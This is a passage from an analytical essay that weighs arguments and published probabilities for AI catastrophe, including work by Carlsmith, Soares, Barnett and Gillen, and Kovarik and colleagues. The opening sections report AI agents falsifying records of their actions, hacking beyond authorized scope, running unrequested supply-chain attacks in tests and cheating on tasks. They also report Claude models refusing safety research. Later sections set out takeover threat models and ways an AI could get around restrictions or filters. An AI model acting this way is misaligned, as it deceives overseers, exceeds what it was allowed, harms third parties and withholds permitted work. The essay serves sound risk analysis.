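The evidence has some serious weaknesses. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it, and it did not closely check the labels for the agents' motives. The rest of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

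The investigation was possible because the agents' reasoning was still readable. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but little into hiding their reasoning. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records. Kokotajlo had hoped that written reasoning would stay faithful, and in this case it seems to have been faithful enough to reveal a great deal.

### Tests of whether agents stay within their task

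On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters to find out what they can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

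According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI examined Mythos 5's part in the incident as an alignment failure. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can pursue its assigned goal by means its operators would never have accepted. If AISI's explanation is right, the incident shows persistence within a task but gives no sign that the agent had brought a goal of its own.

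Behaviour of this kind is common in hacking tests. A week earlier, AISI had reported that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as doing something forbidden or out of scope to achieve the task's goal. An agent that broke into a system for its own purposes would not count, so the cheating rate can't reveal goals beyond the task.

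In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports one comparison in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI's results were less favourable. It tested the models in simulations where they could carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, although nobody had asked them to. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the tests.

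One online critic thinks OpenAI trained Astra to avoid the particular failures OpenAI had already seen, without fixing their cause. The critic notes that Astra's advantage over Sol is enormous in a test based on ExploitGym but only two- or threefold in more realistic work. This reading is plausible, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. But the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% in AISI's figures may partly reflect ability, because those figures count completed attacks, and a more skilled model would complete more of them even if it were no more willing to try.

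Either way, greater capability didn't eliminate the problem. Without being asked, Astra pursued an assigned target through people and systems outside its task. The rates come from separate runs of a simulation, so they can't show whether Astra would carry an aim from one run to the next. They also don't show whether it would keep seeking access once it had what the task required.

### Looking for goals beyond the task

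Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came closer to testing for lasting goals. They used AI models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. An AI that wanted to protect its goals from later correction would have a reason to sabotage that research, even if its task gave it none. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

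Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research. Open refusal is very different from sabotage, because the operators can see it and respond. But it shows that a model can have preferences that didn't come from its latest instructions and that persist when somebody asks for something else. Christiano's example of a model that wants X only because a person asked for X is too simple for these models. Whether such preferences become dangerous depends on what they are about and whether the model acts on them openly. Both models date from 2025, so these results may not apply to the agents behind the incidents of 2026.

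A more direct test of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano would give agents a task that takes several days and cancel it halfway through. If the agents stopped and gave an honest account of their unfinished work, that would favour Christiano. If they carried on secretly, or stopped only after arranging for other agents to continue, Soares's warning would look much stronger. The July attack is a reason to run the test on a group of agents that can leave messages for one another, since an agent that stops when told to may already have passed its task to another.

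## Whether the planning argument supports a high probability of catastrophe

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forecasts near-certain catastrophe in its title. An argument can show that planning AI is dangerous without showing that catastrophe is anywhere near that likely. Someone who gives up the maximizer premise but keeps the forecast therefore needs another reason for the high probability.

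### What a weaker premise does to a probability

A weaker premise is easier to believe because it covers more cases. Every maximizer in the sense used here is also a planner, but many planners are not maximizers. If those planners are less dangerous than maximizers, catastrophe is less likely given the weaker premise than given the stronger one.

Suppose that advanced AI will consist either of maximizers or of planners that are not maximizers. Then

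P(catastrophe) = P(maximizer) × P(catastrophe | maximizer) + P(other planner) × P(catastrophe | other planner).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% sure that advanced AI will be a maximizer, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% from maximizers and 30% from other planners. Their total probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. If they then read the objections to the coherence arguments and lower the 90% to 20%, and nothing else changes, the total falls to 43%.

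| Probability that advanced AI is a maximizer | Total risk, if other planners carry a 30% risk | Risk from other planners needed to keep the total at 88.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 82% |
| 20% | 43% | 87% |
| 0% | 30% | 88.5% |

A 43% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling. But anyone who becomes less confident that AI systems will be maximizers and still puts the risk at 88.5% has to believe that other planners carry a risk of about 87%, and needs to justify that figure.

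Keeping the same total isn't always a mistake. A person may still be 90% sure about maximizers and argue from the planning premise only because critics accept it. Their beliefs haven't changed, so their forecast shouldn't either, but the forecast then still depends on the maximizer premise. Another person may have thought all along that other planners were almost as dangerous, in which case the 30% was never theirs. (Critics can also add a third case. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* finds the arguments for consequentialist planning itself unconvincing, and a reader who agrees will reserve some probability for capable AI that doesn't plan in this way.)

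### The argument for near-certainty

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He reconstructs the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly as follows.

1. AI built with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
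2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and optimize hard for what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with such techniques, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to humans.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Evolution could not have aimed humans directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. An AI that knows what honesty means may still not be honest, but the human concept is more likely to shape what it wants. Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that future AIs will have alien motives, and he goes on to ask what would follow.

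Carlsmith also accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would leave the world with almost nothing of value. His main objection is to inferring what an AI will do from what it most wants. An AI deciding whether to seize power might weigh how much it wants the power, how content it is without seizing it, how averse it is to the methods required, and how much it fears failure. The open-ended preference that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would give it some reason to take over, but its other motives might outweigh that reason. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as if it had essentially no drawbacks for the AI, so that any benefit is enough to justify it.

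The first premise doesn't require a maximizer, but the conclusion requires either an AI that always pursues the world it ranks highest or one so powerful that its other motives hardly matter. A defender can choose the second, because an AI with thousands of ways to take over could probably find one that breaks none of its rules. But Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies equally to an AI with perfect human ideals and perfect moral scruples, which would then take over in a way its scruples allowed. Most of the argument then depends on how easily the AI could take over, and the strangeness of its drives mainly affects what happens afterwards.

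Carlsmith wants developers to build AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks this leaves more room for error than building AI that people would trust to run the universe. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If caring about honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, caring about schmonesty may well do the same for the second. The two concepts only have to agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

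He compares this to recognizing cats. A program can label new photographs of cats correctly even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. If someone asks for the most cat-like image possible, the difference may matter much more, because the search looks for extreme cases. An AI that uses honesty to reject dishonest plans is doing something closer to labelling photographs, since it doesn't have to find the most honest action possible.

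Writers on AI risk have given at least some reasons to think that a slightly wrong *goal* leads to a terrible outcome under extreme optimization. Carlsmith hasn't seen comparable reasons to think that a slightly wrong *disposition to accept human control* leads to a catastrophic grab for power. The case for near-certainty is missing an argument for this second claim, and something like that claim would be needed to put the risk from other planners at 87%.

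In the comments on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, one reader doubted that training could make such a disposition deep enough. The reader expected developers to reward AI mainly for results, so that its most powerful planning would aim at results and treat a rule as an external constraint. An instruction to stop would then look like an obstacle to finishing the task. The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this view, since the agents treated a rule about method in much this way. If the reader is right, the risk from planners that are not maximizers is higher.

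Another reader objected to predicting the behaviour of very intelligent AI from how well present systems behave in new situations. The reader pointed out that a reward maximizer would work well only until it could escape. That is true, but the example assumes a maximizer. A planner with a lasting goal and enough foresight might also hide its intentions, but one would have to show that training produces such a goal.

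Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power. He hoped that AI of intermediate ability would follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did. The agents of July 2026 fell well short of that, although their goal was a passing score, which is easy for humans to understand.

### What difficult tasks require, and what training leaves open

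Gillen, who later disputed Byrnes's reading of Yudkowsky, had tried to fill the gap before the book appeared. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that AI poses a high risk even if it isn't superintelligent or perfectly goal-directed. Both worked at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity.

The planning argument concerns AI that could carry out science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can prepare for every obstacle in such a project, so the system has to recognize for itself which actions lead to the desired outcome. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with a rulebook.

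Barnett and Gillen define a goal about outcomes with mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing tells you about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, *g* whether the goal was achieved, and ε a very small number. A goal concerns outcomes if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε.

Once you know how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A constraint *c* works the other way round:

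MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε,

where *s*₀ is the state of the world in the short term. Once you know what the AI did and what happened around that time, the eventual outcome tells you almost nothing more about whether it kept the rule. You can tell whether researchers have found a cure by looking at the patients afterwards. To find out whether they lied to the volunteers, you have to look at what they told them.

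Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI capable of hard science will choose actions approximately for their outcomes, but say that this doesn't rule out constraints. In a footnote, they decline to infer that it would approximately maximize utility, because they haven't assumed enough about its abilities. So their argument from hard tasks supports the planning premise without using the maximizer premise, and they need something else to show that the planner will be dangerous.

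They find it in "behavioral training", which adjusts a model according to feedback on what it does. Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so the feedback can't distinguish between them. They describe several ways this could happen.

- Developers punish an AI for hacking the program that checks its answers to puzzles. It may come to object to hacking, or it may just come to believe, falsely, that hacking doesn't work. In the second case it may start hacking when it learns the truth.
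- Developers punish an AI for stealing while it earns money. It may learn to earn money honestly, or it may learn to earn money and acquire a separate filter that blocks anything resembling theft. It could later get around the filter by hiring somebody else to steal.
- An AI that runs a factory finds influence over the employees useful, and ends up valuing power over people for its own sake.
- An AI takes its goal from a description at the start of each task. During a much longer task it mistakes some other text for a new description and changes its goal.

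None of these requires a maximizer, and the second shows how an AI could keep a rule throughout training without caring about what the rule is for. Barnett and Gillen stress that a single failure is enough to make an AI misaligned. For example, if training could go wrong in six independent ways, each with a 30% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be about 88%.

However, that would be the chance of misalignment, and they call an AI misaligned if its goals or constraints differ at all from those its developers intended. Thorstad's AI that cares slightly too much about green tea would count as misaligned. Barnett and Gillen separately argue that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could probably escape realistic security, and that it would then very probably pursue something incompatible with human survival or control. The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on this further claim.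 If only half of the misaligned systems in the illustration were misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be 44%.

They also argue that shallow constraints will not hold. An AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They consider deeper constraints possible but hard to specify. Carlsmith's honest AI would have a deeper constraint, because it uses honesty to decide which plans are acceptable.

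Gillen discussed such agents in *Context dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue about planners that also have constraints. An agent's goal might explain why it ran one experiment instead of another, but not why it ran an experiment at all when it could have hacked the server. The other participant expected Gillen to argue either that training selects against such agents or that reflection changes them, two arguments that Byrnes later examined. Either argument, if correct, would raise the risk from planners that don't start out as maximizers, but the evidence for both remains weak.

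Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but think some sections probably contain mistakes that might dramatically change their conclusions. Being fairly confident in each step is not enough to support a forecast of 87%. If an argument has five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a 59% chance. Each step would need a chance of just over 97% to bring the total to 87%. Catastrophe could still happen in some other way if a step failed, but counting those other ways towards the forecast requires estimating their probabilities too.

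### One chance and many developers

Engineers usually learn from failures. The argument from having only one chance is that people can't learn this way from the first AI capable of taking over, because if it takes over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Developers can test AI beforehand only while it has no real opportunity to seize power, and it may not keep behaving well once it has one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, just because it is more intelligent and has more options.

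The claim that developers get only one chance doesn't require the maximizer premise, since a planner can also behave differently when new options appear. But having one chance mostly affects how much harm a failure does. If each attempt at building a safe system has a 30% chance of failing, and developers get three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is less than 3%. If they get only one, the risk is 30%. So a 30% chance of failure could mean a 30% chance of catastrophe, but the argument can't establish that the chance of failure is 87%.

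Carlsmith also thinks the change from safe to dangerous situations might be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no way to seize power, and then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He admits that getting good behaviour to carry over to dangerous situations could still be quite hard. The argument would be much stronger if AI became far more capable before anyone had time to run such tests.

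Some people who share MIRI's worries seem to think that time matters a great deal. In a discussion of *The problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, one participant thought takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before any of it was obviously superintelligent. That would lower the 87% in the example to 29%. This is one person's rough guess, but it suggests how much a near-certain forecast can depend on the speed of progress, which neither premise about decision-making settles.

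The last argument is that many companies and governments want powerful AI, so even if a careful developer succeeds, a careless one may not. Barnett and Gillen know of no way to survive this without a powerful AI that is safe, though they say they would welcome being wrong. One reader made a similar objection to Carlsmith, pointing to the word "anyone" in the book's title. Developers might deliberately build AI with long-term goals to stop others from building something worse.

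Having many developers can turn a moderate risk from each into a very high total risk. With ten independent developers, a risk of about 18.5% from each would give an 87% chance that at least one of them built a catastrophic AI. At 1% each, the total would be less than 10%. This argument doesn't require maximizers either, but it faces the same doubts as Yudkowsky's argument about a single unbounded AI, since developers copy each other's methods, so their risks aren't independent, and a dangerous system would still have to defeat its opponents.

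None of the four arguments strictly requires the maximizer premise, which supports the defenders' case. They show that planners that aren't maximizers could be very dangerous, but each leaves unspecified a number that the 87% figure depends on, such as how often wrong goals are catastrophic or how likely the first attempt is to fail.

### "Could" and "likely"

A critic in an online discussion described a different motte-and-bailey. The modest claim is that advanced AI could be dangerous. The critic accepts this and thinks it needs little evidence, since one could say the same about aliens or large-scale human cloning. The bold claim is that doom is likely. According to the critic, many people who make it say that technical arguments support it. If their belief rests on something else, it is a mistake to debate those arguments as though they were the source of the disagreement.

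Someone replied that "technical" was the wrong test, because people warned of a flood don't much care how well the speaker understands hydrodynamics. They want to know what the surrounding land is like and how sure the speaker is about where the water is coming from. The same person added that many other arguments justify more confident concern about AI.

The point about technical precision is right, but simple arguments about intelligence and conflicting goals may justify great caution about AI without making extinction likely. Similarly, a warning to evacuate before a flood needs less evidence than a prediction that everyone will drown, which requires knowing how high the water will rise and whether the roads are open. The person who replied, however, was not retreating to saying only that catastrophe "could" happen, and claimed to have other reasons for more confidence. The motte-and-bailey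 charge would fit someone who offered only the simple argument when challenged and then went back to predicting catastrophe.

The motte-and-bailey charge doesn't fit Barnett and Gillen, who defend "likely" directly. *Success without dignity* takes a position between the two claims. It considers AI trained first on large amounts of data and then improved with human feedback, and calls danger from this kind of training "likely by default" but not assured.

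"Default" can mean what will happen unless people do something about it, or what will probably happen after everything people are likely to do, and an argument can switch between the two meanings without readers noticing. Barnett and Gillen use the word to mean that they expect catastrophe on the current course of AI development, even with significant countermeasures, unless there are fundamental advances. Their forecast is therefore conditional on those advances not happening. If the risk were 90% without the advances and 10% with them, and the advances had an even chance of arriving in time, the overall risk would be 50%. Quoting the 90% as the chance that AI will kill everyone would ignore the possibility that the advances arrive in time.

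There is a good reason to talk about defaults. In the discussion of *The problem*, someone said that nobody can be very confident about the period between present AI and superintelligence, and connected this to MIRI's habit of talking about "default outcomes". But if that period is so hard to predict, near-certainty about catastrophe is justified only if nearly every path through it leads to catastrophe, which is the claim in dispute.

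### Optimization taken to the limit

A claim about extreme optimization can be true but provide little evidence about the next few generations of AI. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) separate the question of whether such a claim is true from whether it applies to those systems. They formulate an "extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their version, "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but set out a representative argument for it.

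1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A wrongly specified goal gives an agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object, which could give the agent a reason to remove them first.
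4. Restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful agent.

They illustrate the fourth step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, erase the chalk, or find a method its makers never imagined.

Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law because it applies only in the limit of extreme optimization. They don't offer a quantitative version, which would specify how much optimization it takes to cause extinction. They say that even someone sceptical about AI risk could accept the weak version.

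The weak version of the law is compatible with both high and low risk from a particular AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction from an AI with optimization power *x* is *x* / (*x* + *k*), where *k* is an unknown constant. The risk approaches 100% as *x* grows, whatever *k* is, so the weak version holds. But for an AI with *x* = 9, the risk is 90% if *k* = 1 and about 0.9% if *k* = 1,000. Using the law to forecast what a particular AI will do therefore requires evidence about *k*.

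An AI can also be powerful without pursuing a goal to the extreme. The AI travel agent could be a brilliant planner and still stop when it has the ticket. The law covers goals that include rules of conduct as well as goals about outcomes, but only if the agent optimizes them without limit. An AI that merely rejects dishonest plans, as Carlsmith proposes, doesn't try to be as honest as possible. The planning premise doesn't require an AI to pursue anything to the extreme, so it isn't enough to make the law apply to these systems. A defender could argue that competition or reflection will push planners towards optimizing without limit, but that would again be an argument that planners become maximizers or something close to them.

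Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a formal model can easily settle the matter. Their example is a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help settle that dispute, but not if it treats the Moon as stationary. By the same reasoning, a useful model of the extinction argument must include the features of the world that the argument depends on.

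- Human concerns can't be basic ingredients of the model. One in which the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever enforces the restriction, or using something its designers didn't know about.

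The modellers must also have tried to represent the real world reasonably accurately, and experts can prove something rigorous only if they can work out the AI's best strategies. The real world meets every condition except this last one, while toy problems that experts can solve usually leave out something the argument needs. Experiments could avoid the mathematics, but the most informative ones might involve building the AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that present scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI could cause extinction, although they say parts of the problem might still be studied separately.

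If they are right, a convincing model would be hard to build even if the danger were real, so the lack of one is not evidence that AI is safe. The lack of a model doesn't support a forecast of 87% either. A defender can reply that nobody could be expected to prove such a figure, which explains why the argument is missing but gives no reason to choose 87% over 30%.

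## How published probabilities of catastrophe moved

If the high forecasts came from the maximizer premise, people who argued from planning alone should have published lower ones, and anyone who gave up that stronger premise should have lowered theirs. Carlsmith published a detailed estimate that starts from planning, and later criticized the case for near-certainty.

### Carlsmith's six stages

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, says he aims to avoid relying on models of utility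 maximization, so his argument starts from a premise very close to the planning premise.

He divides the argument into six stages and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

1. Timelines: by 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost. (65%)
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them. (80%)
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
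4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. (40%)
6. Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. (95%)

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith left a 20% chance that Incentives is false, mainly because systems that plan and understand power may turn out not to be very useful. Companies might combine many specialized programs instead. If planners are possible and people have strong incentives to build them, the probabilities of the other four stages multiply to about 10%. This is far below the 87% risk from non-maximizing planners required for a near-certain forecast, though Carlsmith's figure covers only the years to 2070.

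He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values at each stage, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He considered the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six stages being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. But the story also felt to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he discussed it most with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

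Carlsmith also doubted that his report had completely avoided assuming that AI systems are maximizers. In a published exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave some probability that the whole habit of treating AI systems as roughly rational maximizers is misguided. He had not framed his report in terms of utility functions, but he expected similar assumptions to be "sneaking in" at various points. Critics allege much the same, but Carlsmith volunteered it, and he listed the possibility of some basic confusion among the reasons his estimate was lower than Soares's.

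In a footnote, Carlsmith addressed the related complaint that arguments for AI risk had "drifted" over time. He saw some of this, but said that for him and various people he knew, the basic argument had stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if something was wrong with their objectives, they might have a reason to disempower humans. This argument doesn't assume that AIs will be maximizers, so people who had always held it had no such premise to give up.

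### The rise to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no reason and no new figures for the six stages.

Shorter timelines could explain the whole increase only if Carlsmith had become practically certain of them. If he had become certain about Timelines and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, and his extra point or two for other scenarios would have brought the total to roughly 10%. Raising Disempowerment from 40% to 78% could explain the increase more easily. Carlsmith had told Soares that he was thinking about revising that figure, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might often be able to take over completely. This is a hint about what changed, but he didn't connect it to the increase in his total.

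He came closer to an explanation in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed. Later the arguments persuaded him, but at a gut level he still expected life to go on as normal, and he took this as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical. By 2023 he gave the feeling less weight. He compares it to that of young men who go to war knowing in the abstract that friends will die, but who don't really expect it until they reach the trenches. He had changed how much he trusted an intuition, which has nothing to do with whether AI maximizes anything.

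The essay also gives the rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. If you are at 5% and think there is a 60% chance that you will later be at 10%, your average future estimate is at least 6%, so you should already be above 5%. Carlsmith's estimate doubled in about 13 months. The rule allows that, but he couldn't consistently have thought it likely in advance.

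Carlsmith later announced a condensed text for an Oxford University Press volume in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. According to a *Summary* whose author asked him for feedback, he still put the probability of catastrophe above 10% in that text. His estimate therefore rose and stayed higher, while his argument relied on planning throughout.

### Soares's 77%

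Soares, one of several people Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report, used a shorter version of the argument from its appendix. This version has three stages: planners become possible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe by disempowering humans. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, for a combined probability of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%, and thought even that was a bit too low.

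Timelines explain little of the difference. Combining Soares's timeline estimate of 85% with Carlsmith's other two figures would give a total of 6%, while combining Carlsmith's 65% with Soares's other two would give 59%.

Soares also reached his figure without assuming maximizers. He suspected his notion of planning was much weaker than Carlsmith's. An AI that designs a working molecular machine has to focus on the few details that affect what the machine will do, out of the vast number it could study. Soares was willing to call that planning in pursuit of an objective. He cared little whether the AI could act directly or only produced designs for people to build.

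Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether planning of this kind is enough for instrumental convergence. He suggested that a squirrel hides nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help it survive, though he admitted he didn't know the science. A program can carry out clever plans in the video game StarCraft and be unable to plan anywhere else. Perhaps an AI could design molecular machines in a similarly rigid way. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of his reply, Soares agreed that such a method would be the best known way to save the world, but did not expect it to be feasible. The two men accept nearly the same premise about planning but disagree about what comes with it. Critics who make the motte-and-bailey charge say defenders leave out this connection.

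Much of the remaining gap concerns how people will behave. Soares thought alignment only had to take longer than the time between one group having a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one, even if it wasn't extraordinarily hard. He expected that if an AI drew up plans to kill everyone, its developers would retrain it until the plans no longer appeared. He cited the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a $10 trillion warning shot, as evidence that societies ignore warnings, and bet that governments would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous.

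Carlsmith replied that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction. He could easily imagine that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, countries would ban research and threaten to bomb each other's large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because the AI would have to be able to do that much damage without being able to kill everyone.

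These reasons combine planning with a low opinion of institutions and an expectation that AI abilities will jump suddenly past the point where a warning is possible. They don't depend on the maximizer premise. Critics can doubt them, but Soares stated them openly as part of his case for a high probability of catastrophe.

### The objection to multiplying stages

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage a probability near one half. With *n* stages the product is then about 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". He thinks people don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already come true. If those stages have come true, there is probably some common cause that also makes the later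 ones more likely.

He suggested that people should also write out the case for survival as a chain of requirements. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares said these weren't his own numbers.)

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and the number of steps in the calculation is no reason to raise it. He also doubted that humanity needs everything in Soares's chain, since it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how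 much it requires.

Soares estimated the risk at 77% using three stages and at about 69% when he quickly assigned numbers to all six. Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report, gave six figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Carlsmith's three-stage version gives 4.6%, slightly less than his six-stage version, though he was used to thinking in six stages by the time he wrote it. Soares's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a figure reached by multiplying stage probabilities, and perhaps to raise it. But it can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because nearly all of that difference remains when both men use the same three stages.

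### The lower estimates

In the twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy published from this group, estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. All the reviewers were assessing the same argument about planners, so disagreement over maximizers can't be the main reason for the spread.

Thorstad gave the lowest estimate. He put Alignment difficulty at 0.1% and Disempowerment at 0.5%, while Carlsmith had put each at 40%. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of planning and more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently. He still objected to instrumental convergence in 2026.

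Thorstad's low estimate doesn't depend on any single doubt. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, his estimate would be 400 times as high and still below 0.01%. But his actual estimate is too low to allow for more than a tiny chance that he is wrong about the argument as a whole. Someone who gave Carlsmith's 5% a 1% chance of being right would have to put the risk at 0.05% or more, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate.

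Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, gave 0.4%. He wanted to know more about the role of planning in the argument, was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it, and thought developers might find it easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. So two of the people who questioned the step from planning to power-seeking gave very low figures, which is what we would expect if that step matters. But Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 0.5% mainly for other reasons. He expected people to correct failures fairly easily, and thought that any AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values.

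Tarsney, who later found that instrumental convergence may tell us little unless an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, gave 3.5%. David Wallace gave 2%, but only because he gave such systems a 10% chance of being possible by 2070. His other figures imply that, if they are possible by then, the risk of disempowerment is about 17%, twice the 8% that Carlsmith's imply. A reader comparing only the totals would think Wallace was less worried about planners than Carlsmith was.

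Open Philanthropy also paid for reviews by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, through the company Good Judgment. They first made forecasts alone and then challenged one another as a team. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their final figures from May 2023.

| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Thorstad | Superforecasters, 2023 |
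|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 69% from these stages, 77% from three | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three stages. They expected planners to arrive and people to want them, and thought it more likely than not that safe ones would be much harder to build. They still put the overall risk at only 1%, because they didn't expect the resulting failures to end in humans losing power. Someone can therefore accept the planning premise, and even that alignment is difficult, without forecasting catastrophe.

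Their medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the risk they gave directly. This could be the effect Soares described, although a group's median answers don't have to multiply to its median total. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees that as largely an ethical question, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters.

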